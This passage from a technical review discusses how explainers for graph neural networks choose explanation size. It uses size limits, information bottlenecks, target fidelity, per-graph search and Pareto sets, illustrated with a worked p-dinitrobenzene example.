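They also suggest a term that encourages neighbouring edges to have similar weights, so that explanations are connected. This affects size too, because leaving out an edge next to an important one then incurs a larger penalty than including it.

### Pruning down to a set number of nodes

SubgraphX uses a hard size limit and searches over whole subgraphs. It starts with the complete input graph and removes nodes until at most $N_{min}$ remain. Despite its name, $N_{min}$ is the maximum size of the explanation. Yuan and colleagues organise the possible removals as a tree and explore it with Monte Carlo tree search. The search first favours removals it has rarely tried, then concentrates on those that have led to high scores. It returns the highest-scoring subgraph among those where a path of removals stopped.

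If each step removes one node, all the candidates have exactly $N_{min}$ nodes. The search passes through larger subgraphs but never reaches smaller ones. This may be why SubgraphX's score on BA-2Motifs fell as its budget rose.

The score is a Shapley value, a way of dividing the gains of a team among its members that comes from game theory. SubgraphX treats the candidate subgraph *S* as one player and each remaining node as another. If *P* is the set of all players, the score is

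$$\phi(S) = \sum_{C \subseteq P \setminus \{S\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|P|-|C|-1)!}{|P|!}\left[f(C \cup S) - f(C)\right]$$

The players join in random order, and the score is how much the GNN's output rises, on average, when *S* joins.

This score can distinguish between explanations that look equally good when the GNN is given only the explanation. With the idealised NO₂ detector, adding one nitro group of p-dinitrobenzene changes the output from "no" to "yes" unless all three atoms of the other group are already present. In a random order, the group comes after all three of those atoms with probability 1/4, so its score is 0.75. A connected subgraph containing both groups always changes the output, so it scores 1.

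But such a subgraph needs ten atoms, including one side of the ring. If $N_{min}$ is six, SubgraphX can return only one group plus three other atoms, and the score is still 0.75. If $N_{min}$ is ten, both groups fit. If it is 16, the whole molecule also scores 1. The Shapley value is therefore higher when the explanation is complete but no lower when it is padded, so only the limit restricts padding.

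Yuan and colleagues use an approximation that removes some of this advantage. For a GNN with *L* layers, they include only players within *L* hops of the candidate, and they sample random teams instead of trying all of them. The oxygens of the second nitro group are six bonds from the first group's nitrogen, so with a three-layer GNN they are never among the players. By the formula, one nitro group alone therefore scores 1, the same as both together. But pooling can make distant groups redundant with each other even if they exchange no messages.

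### Paying for information instead of edges

A different approach limits how much the explanation reveals about the input graph. *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition* looks for a subgraph that is as informative as possible about the label but contains little redundant or noisy structure. As an objective, this is

$$\max_{S}\; I(Y; S) - \beta\, I(G; S)$$

The first term measures the explanation's information about the prediction *Y*, and the second subtracts $\beta$ times its information about the input graph *G*. Zhang, Chen and colleagues put the weight on the other term and minimize $I(G;S) + \alpha H(Y \mid S)$. Here $\alpha$ is $1/\beta$, so explanations become more informative as $\alpha$ rises or $\beta$ falls.

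The penalty weight $\beta$ is useful only below 1. The GNN's prediction depends only on *G*, so *S* can't contain more information about the prediction than about the graph. If $\beta$ is 1 or more, the objective is therefore never above zero, and an empty explanation, which scores zero, is always optimal.

An explanation can grow in size without gaining information. If every molecule in a dataset contains the same carbon ring, including the ring in an explanation doesn't help identify the molecule. Its six bonds add no information, but a person still has to look at them. Chen, Amara and colleagues consider information the more fundamental measure because counting edges ignores what the node and edge features contain. They also think that measuring information adapts better to graphs of different sizes. These are good reasons if the aim is compression, but weaker ones if the aim is an explanation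 that is quick to read.

The information term is also too hard to calculate exactly. A common substitute compares each edge's probability $p_e$ with a fixed prior probability *r*, and adds up the differences:

$$\sum_e \left[p_e \log\frac{p_e}{r} + (1-p_e)\log\frac{1-p_e}{1-r}\right]$$

Averaged over the graphs, this sum is an upper bound on the information. Its effect on explanation size depends largely on the prior. With *r* = 0.5, an edge adds 0.37 to the sum whether its probability is 0.9 or 0.1, so keeping an edge is penalized no more than dropping it. With *r* = 0.1, an edge with a probability of 0.9 adds 1.76, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds nothing. Choosing a low prior therefore in effect means choosing a low explanation density, even though the method has no explicit size limit.

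A deeper problem is that the bottleneck objective can have a trivial solution, in which the explanation signals the label but is otherwise independent of the input graph. Huang, Shirani and Luo prove this for a large class of explanation tasks in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*. Suppose an explainer returned a carbon–carbon bond whenever the GNN predicted "yes" and a carbon–hydrogen bond whenever it predicted "no". Anyone who knew this code could read the label from the bond, but would learn almost nothing else about the molecule. The explanation would still score very well on the bottleneck objective.

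In practice, explainers usually estimate the label information by running the GNN on the subgraph, so a code only works if the GNN responds to it. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because GNNs can respond unpredictably to fragments. Huang and colleagues note that the result may be a few disconnected edges. So a very small explanation with a good score may not be a concise account of what the model relied on.

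### Choosing the fidelity and letting the size follow

Zorro reverses the usual arrangement. The user sets the fidelity, and the size is whatever it takes to reach it. The measure is RDT-Fidelity, the share of random replacements outside the explanation that leave the prediction unchanged. Its name comes from rate-distortion theory, which studies how far a message can be compressed before too much of it is lost. *Zorro* defines it as

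$$\mathcal{F}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{Z}\left[\mathbb{1}\left(\Phi(X) = \Phi(X \odot M_S + Z \odot (1 - M_S))\right)\right]$$

Here *X* holds the features of all nodes that can affect the prediction, $M_S$ marks the feature values in the explanation, *Z* holds random replacements, and $\Phi$ gives the predicted label. Zorro keeps the edges in place and draws each replacement from that feature's values in the dataset.

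Finding the smallest explanation that reaches a given target is computationally intractable, so Zorro proceeds greedily:

1. Start with nothing, and pick the single node or feature that gives the highest RDT-Fidelity.
2. From the ten most promising remaining nodes and the ten most promising features, add whichever one raises RDT-Fidelity most.
3. Stop once RDT-Fidelity exceeds the target, $\tau$.

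How much the target affects the explanation's size depends on the model. Suppose the idealised NO₂ detector checks the elements of the atoms in each nitro group, and a random replacement gives an atom the right element one time in four. (This ignores feature selection and any new nitro groups the replacements might create.) With no atoms fixed, the detector outputs "yes" 3% of the time. Fixing one, two and then all three atoms of a nitro group raises this to 8%, 26% and 100%. Any target from 0.27 to just below 1 therefore gives the same three-atom explanation, which leaves out the second nitro group because the first already guarantees the prediction.

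The target matters more for real GNNs. *Zorro* reports results for targets of 0.85 and 0.98 on three networks of scientific papers. It gives sizes as entropies, which the table shows as typical counts. This conversion is possible because each selected element has equal weight.

| Dataset and GNN | Nodes, τ = 0.85 | Nodes, τ = 0.98 | Features, τ = 0.85 | Features, τ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 3.6 | 4.9 | 7 | 15 |
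| Cora, GIN | 6.7 | 8.8 | 33 | 77 |
| CiteSeer, GCN | 2.9 | 3.5 | 6 | 13 |
| CiteSeer, GIN | 3.9 | 4.9 | 39 | 108 |
| PubMed, GCN | 2.9 | 4.5 | 5 | 13 |
| PubMed, GIN | 5.9 | 8.8 | 11 | 25 |

Raising the target from 0.85 to 0.98 added at most about three nodes but at least roughly doubled the number of features, so counting only nodes would have missed most of the growth. At the same target, explanations of GIN needed more nodes than explanations of GCN on every dataset, and up to eight times as many features. Fixing the explanation size would have concealed this difference. The difference might mean that GIN uses more of the input, or that random features disrupt its predictions more easily.

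The target applies only to the kind of replacement that Zorro uses. On PubMed, with Zorro's explanations at $\tau$ = 0.98, GIN kept its prediction in 97% of random replacements on average. When everything outside the explanation was set to zero instead, GIN kept its prediction for only 87% of the nodes. The same target can also be easier to reach on one dataset than on another. With no explanation at all, GCN kept its prediction in 36% of random replacements on PubMed and 15% on Cora.

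*Zorro* also describes a variant for redundant evidence, which repeats the search without the elements already chosen until what remains can't reach the target.

### A prior size and a density

OPEN, the 2025 explainer whose fidelity generally improved as its density setting rose, uses two controls. During training, it compares the number of nodes in each explanation, *n*, with an expected number, $n_0$. Let $\Delta$ be how much worse the GNN's prediction loss is on the explanation than on the whole graph. When $\Delta$ is positive, Zhang and colleagues add the term

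$$\frac{1}{\Delta + \varepsilon}\cdot\frac{n - n_0}{n_0}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An explanation with more nodes than expected incurs a penalty, and one with fewer gets a reward. Dividing by $\Delta$ makes the pressure strongest when the explanation already works nearly as well as the whole graph. For an explanation with 14 nodes where seven were expected, the penalty is about 10 if $\Delta$ is 0.1 and about 1 if $\Delta$ is 1.

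It's sensible to shrink an explanation mainly once it predicts well. But under this formula, worse predictions can also lower the penalty on an oversized explanation, so OPEN relies on its other training terms to prevent that. When the explanation predicts at least as well as the whole graph, a second formula applies, which generally favours fewer nodes whatever the value of $n_0$.

After training, a separate rule decides how many edges to return. OPEN ranks the edges by probability and keeps the top

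$$k = \lceil d \cdot |E| \rceil$$

where *d* is the density setting, |*E*| is the number of edges in the input graph and the brackets mean rounding up. If *k* is below a set minimum, OPEN uses the minimum. The default density is 0.35 for Cora and 0.1 for Motif, a set of synthetic graphs. For p-dinitrobenzene, and ignoring the minimum, these settings would give six bonds and two bonds. The first has room for both nitro groups, but the second doesn't, whatever OPEN learned about size during training.

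The published procedure does not explain why OPEN kept only 21% of the edges in the Cora test described earlier. Rounding up and the minimum could explain results above the setting, such as 36% in another Cora test and 16% in a Motif test. Anyone comparing OPEN with another explainer should therefore use the measured density.

### What the user has to know

Each of these controls replaces the question of how large an explanation should be with a different question, and some of these questions are easier to answer than others.

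| Control | What the user sets | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Limit or budget | A number of nodes or edges | How large the relevant part of each graph is, or how much a reader can take in |
| Density | A share of the graph | Whether the relevant part grows in proportion to the graph |
| Size penalty | A price per edge | How much fidelity an edge is worth, on the scale of that objective |
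| Information bottleneck | A price for information, often also a prior | How much of the graph's information the prediction requires, and the expected share of edges |
| Target fidelity | An acceptable failure rate | Which replacements for the rest of the graph are realistic |

A size limit is the easiest method to understand, but someone has to choose its value. Setting it to the size of the planted motif gives the explainer information that nobody has for a real graph, so good results at that size may not carry over. On real data, Ying and colleagues used a limit of 10 for both molecules and Reddit discussion threads. Cedro and Martens based their limit of seven nodes on human memory, which is unrelated to how much of the graph the model relies on.

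Chen, Amara and colleagues call it problematic to apply one limit to graphs of different sizes. They mention a share of the graph as the alternative, but add that the share is also hard to choose because of the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. A fixed share also assumes that the explanation grows with the graph, which is often false for motifs. If a chemist attaches a long carbon chain to nitrobenzene, the molecule may have five times as many bonds, but the nitro group still has two nitrogen–oxygen bonds. A share that was right for the small molecule would then return five times as many bonds.

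A penalty per edge is the hardest setting to choose in advance, because its effect depends on the model's confidence, the form of the objective and even whether the software stores each edge twice. The only practical way to set it is to try several values and check the resulting sizes. A target fidelity is easier to justify to someone outside the field, who would understand "the prediction survives 98% of random changes to everything else" but not "λ = 0.005". However, the user has to accept whatever size results, which was about 108 features for GIN on CiteSeer. EiG-Search needs none of these settings, because it compares subgraphs of different sizes and keeps the one with the best fidelity difference.

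## How can a size be chosen for a particular graph?

Most explainers apply one size setting to every graph in a dataset. Lu and colleagues argue that an explainer should find the size separately for each graph. To show why, they compare p-dinitrobenzene with nitrobenzene, which has only one nitro (NO₂) group. The task is still to detect whether a molecule contains at least one such group.

| | p-Dinitrobenzene | Nitrobenzene |
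|---|---|---|
| Bonds in the molecule | 16 | 14 |
| Nitrogen–oxygen bonds | 4 | 2 |
| Sparsity that keeps exactly those bonds | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Bonds kept at a sparsity of 0.75 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Bonds kept at a sparsity of 0.86 | 2.3 | 2 |

A sparsity of 0.75 is exactly right for p-dinitrobenzene, but for nitrobenzene it adds one or two irrelevant bonds, depending on the rounding. A sparsity of 0.86 is right for nitrobenzene but keeps only about half of the relevant bonds in p-dinitrobenzene. A fixed count does no better, since four bonds are two too many for nitrobenzene.

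With a fixed sparsity, a reader can't tell which bonds the model uses and which only fill the quota. This is a larger problem than one extra bond in itself, which would hardly confuse a chemist. At a sparsity of 0.75, the explanation for benzene would contain three of its 12 bonds, even though the detector's output is "no" and none of those bonds is the reason for it.

### Testing every cut of a ranking

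EiG-Search, Lu and colleagues' explainer, chooses the size by trial:

1. Run the GNN on the whole graph, then once more for each edge with that edge removed. The edge's score is the fall in the probability of the predicted class.
2. Sort the edges by score.
3. For each *k*, take the *k* highest-scoring edges as the explanation and calculate its fidelity difference.
4. Return the explanation with the largest fidelity difference.

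Lu and colleagues write the score for a set of edges $E_t$ as

$$s(E_t) = \frac{f(G) - f(G \setminus E_t)}{|A - A^t|}$$

where $A$ is the graph's adjacency matrix, which records its edges, and $A^t$ is the same matrix with the edges in $E_t$ set to zero. If the set is a single edge of an unweighted graph, the denominator is the same for every edge and doesn't affect the ranking. Both directions of an undirected edge count as one set, so the method removes them together.

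The search tests only one subgraph per size. Lu and colleagues' pseudocode tries each size from two edges to one fewer than the whole graph. For p-dinitrobenzene, this takes 45 runs of the GNN: one on the whole molecule, 16 to score the bonds and 28 to test 14 sizes. Testing every possible subgraph would take tens of thousands of runs.

In the earlier example, explanations of p-dinitrobenzene with two, four and eight bonds had fidelity differences of −0.03, 0.74 and 0.65. Of these three, EiG-Search picks the one with the largest difference, which consists of the four nitrogen–oxygen bonds. It doesn't require the size to be set in advance, so it could return two bonds for nitrobenzene.

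EiG-Search is also fast. On Mutagenicity, a dataset of 4,337 molecules, it took 0.14 seconds per explanation, compared with 1.44 for GNNExplainer and 420 for SubgraphX. At those speeds, explaining the whole dataset would take ten minutes with EiG-Search and three weeks with SubgraphX. PGExplainer took only 0.03 seconds per molecule, but it first needed 16 minutes of training. Lu and colleagues call EiG-Search linear because the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of edges. But each run also takes longer on a larger graph, so the total time should grow faster than linearly.

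The search works with any ranking. Lu and colleagues added it to GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, Integrated Gradients and two simpler gradient-based explainers, and tested them on MUTAG, BA-2Motifs and Mutagenicity. The search improved the fidelity difference for all five. EiG-Search still did better than any of them, which suggests that its edge ranking also helps.

### Is the best-scoring size the right size?

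However, Lu and colleagues judge the explanations by the same score that the search maximises. If the search tries every size and keeps the best, its score can't be lower than the score of the same ranking cut at any one of those sizes, so the gains would appear even if the chosen sizes were wrong. The gains show that the choice of size matters for the fidelity difference, but testing whether the sizes are right requires another measure.

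On three synthetic datasets, Lu and colleagues also checked how well the edge scores separate a planted motif from the rest of the graph. EiG-Search had an AUC of 0.999 on BA-Shapes and 0.947 on Tree-Grid, where another explainer reached 0.995. But AUC measures how well the edges are ranked, regardless of where the search cuts the ranking, so it doesn't test the chosen size. Their drawings of EiG-Search finding the house and ring motifs in BA-2Motifs are better evidence about size, but they cover only a few examples.

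Maximising the fidelity difference can also favour very large explanations. If the GNN's output for an empty graph is low, the whole molecule can outscore the four nitrogen–oxygen bonds, by 0.85 to 0.74 in the earlier example. The pseudocode excludes the whole molecule, but if the GNN's output for a single carbon–hydrogen bond is close to its output for an empty graph, an explanation that leaves out only that bond would score about the same as the whole molecule, and EiG-Search would return 15 of the 16 bonds.

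This doesn't happen with every GNN. In the example where a carbon ring was evidence for a rival class, the fidelity difference was 0.87 for the four nitrogen–oxygen bonds and 0.45 for the whole molecule, so the search would gain nothing by adding the rest. Whether EiG-Search returns a small subgraph therefore depends partly on the GNN's output for nearly empty graphs, which are unlike anything in its training data. In the earlier example of a classifier that requires a particular 100-edge ring and at least 250 edges in total, the search would add 150 irrelevant edges to the ring to reach that minimum.

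Redundant evidence causes trouble one step earlier, in the ranking. The idealised NO₂ detector still outputs "yes" for p-dinitrobenzene after any single bond is deleted, so all 16 bonds score zero and their order is arbitrary. The search then keeps adding bonds until it has three of the four nitrogen–oxygen bonds, which in a random order takes about ten bonds on average. A real GNN might become slightly less confident with each missing bond, which would be enough to rank them correctly. But in the invented figures used earlier, deleting a whole nitro group lowers the probability only from 0.95 to 0.93, so the ranking would depend on very small differences.

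Lu and colleagues' formula can score sets of edges as well as single ones, so one remedy is to score pairs. p-Dinitrobenzene has only 120 pairs of bonds, and four of them, each made up of one bond from each nitro group, would change the idealised detector's answer. A neighbourhood with 1,000 edges would have almost 500,000 pairs to test.

### Reading the size from a flat stretch in the curve

Zheng and colleagues use F-Fidelity, which scores explanations on a fine-tuned copy of the model and limits how much of the input it deletes. They argue that one can infer the size of the true explanation from the shape of the F-Fidelity+ curve.

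Suppose an input has $N$ elements, such as pixels or edges, and the model relies on $c$ of them. An explainer ranks those $c$ elements first. To score an explanation of size $s$, F-Fidelity+ deletes a share $\alpha$ of it at random, but never more than $\beta N$ elements. The expected number of relevant elements among those deleted is

$$\min(\alpha s,\, \beta N) \cdot \frac{\min(s, c)}{s}$$

The table shows this number for an input with 1,000 elements and the default settings, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

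| Explanation size | Elements deleted | Relevant ones deleted, if *c* = 100 | Relevant ones deleted, if *c* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 150 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| 200 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 300 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| 400 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| 800 | 100 | 13 | 38 |

If 100 elements matter, the number rises until the explanation has 100 elements, stays flat up to 200 and then falls. Between 100 and 200, a larger explanation means more deletions, but a smaller share of them remove elements that matter, and the two effects cancel out. Deletions reach their limit at 200, so adding more elements only lowers that share. If 300 elements matter, the number is flat from 200 to 300 instead.

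One end of the flat stretch is therefore always at $\beta N / \alpha$, here 200, which the evaluator knows in advance. The other end is at the true size. Changing $\beta$ moves only the first end, so an evaluator can tell the two apart by drawing the curve for several values of $\beta$.

Zheng and colleagues prove part of this. Their theorem says that the expected score increases up to the true size and decreases once the explanation is larger than both the true size and $\beta N/\alpha$. The flat stretch in between is what they found in experiments. The proof rests on strong assumptions:

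- The elements fall into tiers of importance, and the prediction depends only on how many elements of each tier remain.
- One more element from a higher tier counts for more than any number from lower tiers.
- The explainer ranks elements by their exact Shapley values.
- The fine-tuned copy is reliable for any deletion within the limit.
- Every input has the same number of elements in each tier.

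They tested the idea on images of coloured digits, with each digit rescaled to fill 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the image. For several values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the flat stretches appeared where the theory predicted, although the curves bent gradually instead of having sharp corners. This is encouraging, but in each test every digit filled the same share of the image. In a dataset that mixes nitrobenzene with p-dinitrobenzene, the average curve would blend two sizes, so one would need a separate curve for each molecule.

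Molecules also violate the assumption about tiers. The idealised detector still outputs "yes" for p-dinitrobenzene when both bonds of one nitro group are missing, but "no" when each group is missing one bond. Both cases remove two relevant bonds, so the number removed doesn't by itself determine the output.

The method can nevertheless work on this molecule if the limit is higher. The default limit of 10% gives a score of zero at every size, but a limit of 25% allows F-Fidelity to delete up to four bonds. Assuming that the fine-tuned copy still behaves like the idealised detector, the scores at even sizes are:

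| Bonds in the explanation | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Fidelity+ | 0 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

The score jumps at four bonds, changes little up to eight, where $\beta N/\alpha$ lies, and then falls, so the correct size is easy to see. However, the fine-tuned copy must handle molecules that lack a quarter of their bonds, and in Zheng and colleagues' image experiments, agreement with the original model fell as $\beta$ increased. The size read from such a curve might therefore be right for the copy rather than for the GNN being explained.

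### Returning several sizes

An explainer could also return several explanations of different sizes and leave the choice to the reader, but it would need a way to discard the bad ones. The usual rule, from multi-objective optimisation, is to discard any explanation that is dominated by another. One explanation dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. An explanation that no other dominates is Pareto-optimal.

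The table applies this rule to the earlier example, using Fidelity−, Fidelity+ and the number of bonds as the measures. The added row includes two ring bonds, which are assumed not to affect the GNN's output.

| Explanation of p-dinitrobenzene | Bonds | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One nitro group | 2 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Yes |
| One nitro group and two ring bonds | 4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | No |
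| Both nitro groups | 4 | 0.01 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Both nitro groups and four more bonds | 8 | 0.00 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Whole molecule | 16 | 0.00 | 0.85 | Yes |

The rule discards the padded version of the single nitro group but keeps everything else, including the whole molecule. The eight-bond explanation is kept only because its Fidelity− is better by 0.01. Pareto optimality is good for eliminating wasteful explanations, but it often leaves more than one size to choose from. It settles the size when there is no trade-off. In the example with a rival class, the four nitrogen–oxygen bonds had the best Fidelity−, the best Fidelity+ and the fewest bonds of the three explanations, so they dominated the other two.

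*Generating Skyline Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Qiu, Che and colleagues, 2025) builds an explainer on this idea, "skyline" being the database term for a Pareto-optimal set. The explainer returns at most *k* subgraphs, where the user chooses *k*, and uses the same three measures by default. To avoid keeping near-duplicates, it treats an explanation as dominated if another comes within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ of it on every measure and is at least as good on one. If $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and Fidelity− is reversed so that higher is better, the explainer drops the eight-bond explanation above, because its advantage of 1.00 over 0.99 is too small to count.

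If more than *k* subgraphs remain, the goal is to return the *k* that together dominate the most alternatives. Qiu and colleagues prove that finding this set is NP-hard, even with only three measures, so they approximate it. For node classification, their main algorithm starts with the target node's whole neighbourhood and removes edges from the outermost hop inwards. It runs the GNN on each candidate and on the rest of the graph, and considers only candidates that reproduce the label on their own or change it when deleted. Once it has *k* subgraphs, it swaps in a new one only if the set then dominates enough additional alternatives.

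Among the candidates that the algorithm has visited, the result is guaranteed to dominate at least a quarter as many alternatives as the best possible set. The guarantee doesn't account for good subgraphs that the peeling never reaches.

Qiu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a network of Bitcoin transactions, in which a GNN has labelled one address "illicit". Their explainer returns three subgraphs. One shows a "peel chain", in which a launderer splits off small amounts in a long sequence of transfers. Another shows a "spindle", in which money reaches one destination through many shadow addresses. The third combines both patterns. An investigator who saw only one subgraph might miss half the evidence. This is a good argument for giving several explanations, though it concerns differences in content more than in size.

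With up to ten subgraphs per explanation on Cora, the explainer's average over the three measures was 1.34 times GNNExplainer's and 2.81 times that of CF², which combines sufficiency and necessity in one weighted objective. These averages are themselves weighted sums, with equal weights, though Qiu and colleagues criticise other methods for using weighted sums. They also report how close each explainer's best subgraph comes to the best known value on each measure, but that comparison favours a method with ten attempts over one with a single attempt. Ten subgraphs are also a lot to read, even if each is small. Two or three would be more practical if the aim is to let someone choose a size.

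Liu and colleagues, whose user study found that people rarely accept explanations with low simulatability, had already searched for Pareto-optimal explanations in 2021, using the study's two measures, faithfulness and counterfactual relevance. They rejected a weighted sum of the two because the weight is hard to choose and because a low value on either measure made participants less willing to accept the explanation, and a high value on the other did not make up for it.

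Their algorithm is a depth-first search, which follows one sequence of choices as far as it goes before it backs up and tries another. It uses only the GNN's predictions, so it also works when the model's owner keeps the parameters private. The search caps the number of nodes in an explanation but doesn't treat size as an objective. It shows the trade-offs available below a given size, which the user still has to choose. It also doesn't limit the number of explanations. In Qiu and colleagues' tests it could return almost 200 subgraphs for one query, too many for a reader who wants a short explanation.

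### What a change of weights can reveal

Instead of returning a set, an explainer can let the user adjust how much each goal matters. Verma and colleagues tested this with three goals: fidelity, stability when the input graph changes slightly, and what they call interpretability. The interpretability score measures how well an explanation matches a library of familiar motifs, with more credit for motifs that are typical of the predicted class. They fixed the budget at ten edges and varied the weights. Let

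$$\rho = \frac{w_f}{w_f + w_i}$$

be the weight on fidelity as a share of the combined weight on fidelity and interpretability. On MUTAG, the two goals conflicted, and the scan had three parts:

- Up to a $\rho$ of about 0.27, fidelity rose and interpretability stayed the same.
- From there to about 0.64, fidelity rose and interpretability fell.
- Above 0.64, fidelity stopped rising and interpretability continued to fall.

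A user would therefore have little reason to choose a value outside the middle range. Below that range, raising the value improves fidelity without losing familiar motifs, while above it the explanation loses those motifs and becomes no more faithful. The value of $\rho$ alone accounted for 77% of the variation in fidelity and 92% of the variation in interpretability, with one of the two similarity measures used.

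On BA-2Motifs, fidelity and interpretability rose and fell together, and $\rho$ explained almost none of the variation in interpretability. Verma and colleagues attribute the difference from MUTAG to the motif libraries. The BA-2Motifs library contains only the ring and the house that determine the labels, so the most familiar subgraph is also the most faithful. The MUTAG library contains about 20 chemical groups, many of them only loosely related to the GNN's decision. A synthetic dataset can therefore hide the trade-off, because the experimenter already knows which motifs determine the labels and can limit the library to them.

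The motif score only roughly approximates what a person finds readable. The matching procedure ignores the difference between single and double bonds, so the library contains some motifs twice under different names. The weights are also hard to interpret. On MUTAG, a nominal ten-to-one preference for fidelity was at least 24 to one in the actual score, because the two measures have different scales.

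The sweep used a single budget, so it doesn't show how fidelity trades off against size. Verma and colleagues tested several budgets, which gives a little more evidence about the effect of size. On MUTAG, interpretability rose with the budget until explanations were about as large as the average motif in the library, then levelled off. On the synthetic datasets, it jumped once the budget was large enough for a whole motif. If a specialist can supply a suitable library, the budget at which interpretability levels off is a reasonable first guess.

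Verma and colleagues also acknowledge that some optimal explanations cannot be found with any choice of weights. The three-bond explanation that no penalty per bond could produce is one of them. Neither the two-bond nor the four-bond explanation dominates it, but its Fidelity− of 0.045 is worse than their average of 0.03, so one of those two always has a better weighted sum.

Setting a limit on one measure and optimising the other avoids this problem, and a limit is easier to explain than a weight. The limit can apply to either size or fidelity. For example, the smallest explanation with a Fidelity− below 0.046 has three bonds. Verma and colleagues suggest this as an extension of their method.

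### Sizes that match familiar units

For some graphs, the natural choice is between a few levels of detail. Ji, Shi and colleagues consider metal–organic frameworks in *Stratified GNN Explanations through Sufficient Expansion*. These are porous materials whose atoms form building units, which link into a larger structure. A chemist may want to know which units matter and how they connect, or which atoms matter within a unit.

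Their explainer, STFExplainer, takes a hierarchy of clusters as input. At each level, it combines the GNN's node vectors into one vector per cluster and scores the links between clusters, much as PGExplainer scores edges. The GNN can't take clusters as input, so the method expands the selected part into all its atoms and bonds before testing it. For p-dinitrobenzene, the clusters could be the ring and the two nitro groups, which would leave a few sizes to choose from instead of 16.

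On measures such as fidelity and recall, STFExplainer did 11% better on average than the best alternative on real data and 8% better on synthetic data. It needs predefined clusters, though, which here came from domain knowledge or from the way the dataset was built. The full expansion also includes every bond in a selected cluster, whether or not the GNN uses it. Because the method trains separately for each level, the explanations may not be nested even though the clusters are. Someone who zooms in on a highlighted unit might find that the important atoms at the next level are outside it.

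*View-based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* uses a different pair of layers, with a subgraph for each graph and a small set of patterns that summarises the subgraphs for a whole class. For the NO₂ detector, the pattern could be a single nitro group, and the subgraphs would contain one copy for nitrobenzene and two for p-dinitrobenzene. The reader learns the pattern only once, so a complete explanation with several copies takes little extra effort to read.

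### A procedure for one graph

The methods above suggest a way to choose a size with any explainer that ranks edges. The experiments give some support to each step, but the steps haven't been tested together.

1. Before looking at any results, decide what counts as size, how to remove edges, and how much loss of fidelity is acceptable.
2. Cut the ranking at many sizes and plot Fidelity+ and Fidelity− for each.
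3. At every size, plot the average scores of at least ten random subgraphs that have gone through the same processing.
4. Take the smallest size at which both fidelities are within the tolerance of their best values. Ignore any size at which random subgraphs do about as well.
5. Check that size with Robust Fidelity or F-Fidelity. If the robust score still rises when the next few edges are added, include them.
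6. Report the whole curve along with the chosen size.

The table shows the procedure for p-dinitrobenzene with the idealised detector and label-based scores. It assumes the explainer ranks the two bonds of one nitro group first and those of the other group next. Robust Fidelity+ deletes each bond of the explanation with probability 0.1.

| Bonds | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ | Fidelity−, random | Fidelity+, random | Robust Fidelity+ |
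|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.036 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.036 |
| 12 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.036 |
| 16 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.036 |

The ordinary scores are perfect from three bonds onwards, so step 4 selects three and misses one relevant bond. Adding the fourth bond almost doubles the robust score, and adding more doesn't change it, so step 5 corrects the size to four. For nitrobenzene, the same steps give two bonds. Deleting a single bond is enough to change the answer, but that bond alone can't reproduce it, and the robust score stops rising at two.

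The random columns help avoid choosing too many bonds. Twelve bonds look as good as four on ordinary fidelity, but deleting 12 random bonds changes the answer 90% of the time, so a high Fidelity+ at that size is little evidence that the ranking is good. Choosing the size with the largest lead over random subgraphs would also be a mistake. Random subgraphs do worst when they are small, so that rule favours small explanations, and here it would select three bonds.

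The number of random draws the robust check needs depends on the deletion probability. With a probability of 0.1, reliably distinguishing 0.019 from 0.036 for a single molecule would take well over a thousand draws. With a probability of 0.5, the two values become 0.38 and 0.56, and a little over a hundred draws are enough. But the GNN then has to handle more heavily damaged molecules, so it is worth checking how quickly its accuracy falls under random deletions before raising the probability.

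The rest of the procedure takes little compute for small graphs. An average molecule in Mutagenicity has 31 edges. Testing every size with ten random subgraphs takes 22 runs of the GNN per size, or about 700 in total. For a neighbourhood with thousands of edges, one can double the size with each test and then test more sizes in the range where the curve bends.

The tolerance is still a judgement, and it should depend on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to check that a prediction had a sensible basis can drop the requirement on Fidelity+ and accept one nitro group. An auditor who needs to know everything that could have produced the decision should keep that requirement and give the robust check more weight than saving a few edges. Zorro's users make a similar choice when they set a target fidelity, but they see only the explanation that meets the target, not how close a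 smaller one came.

Sometimes no size passes step 4. On the political statements in LIAR, the target node alone reproduced every prediction, so a curve for those graphs would show that the neighbours hardly matter. It's better to report that than to return an arbitrary subgraph. In other cases the curve is flat over a wide range, so the exact size can be chosen for convenience. If the curve rises slowly without a clear bend, it would be more honest to show a small and a large explanation side by side than to choose a single size.
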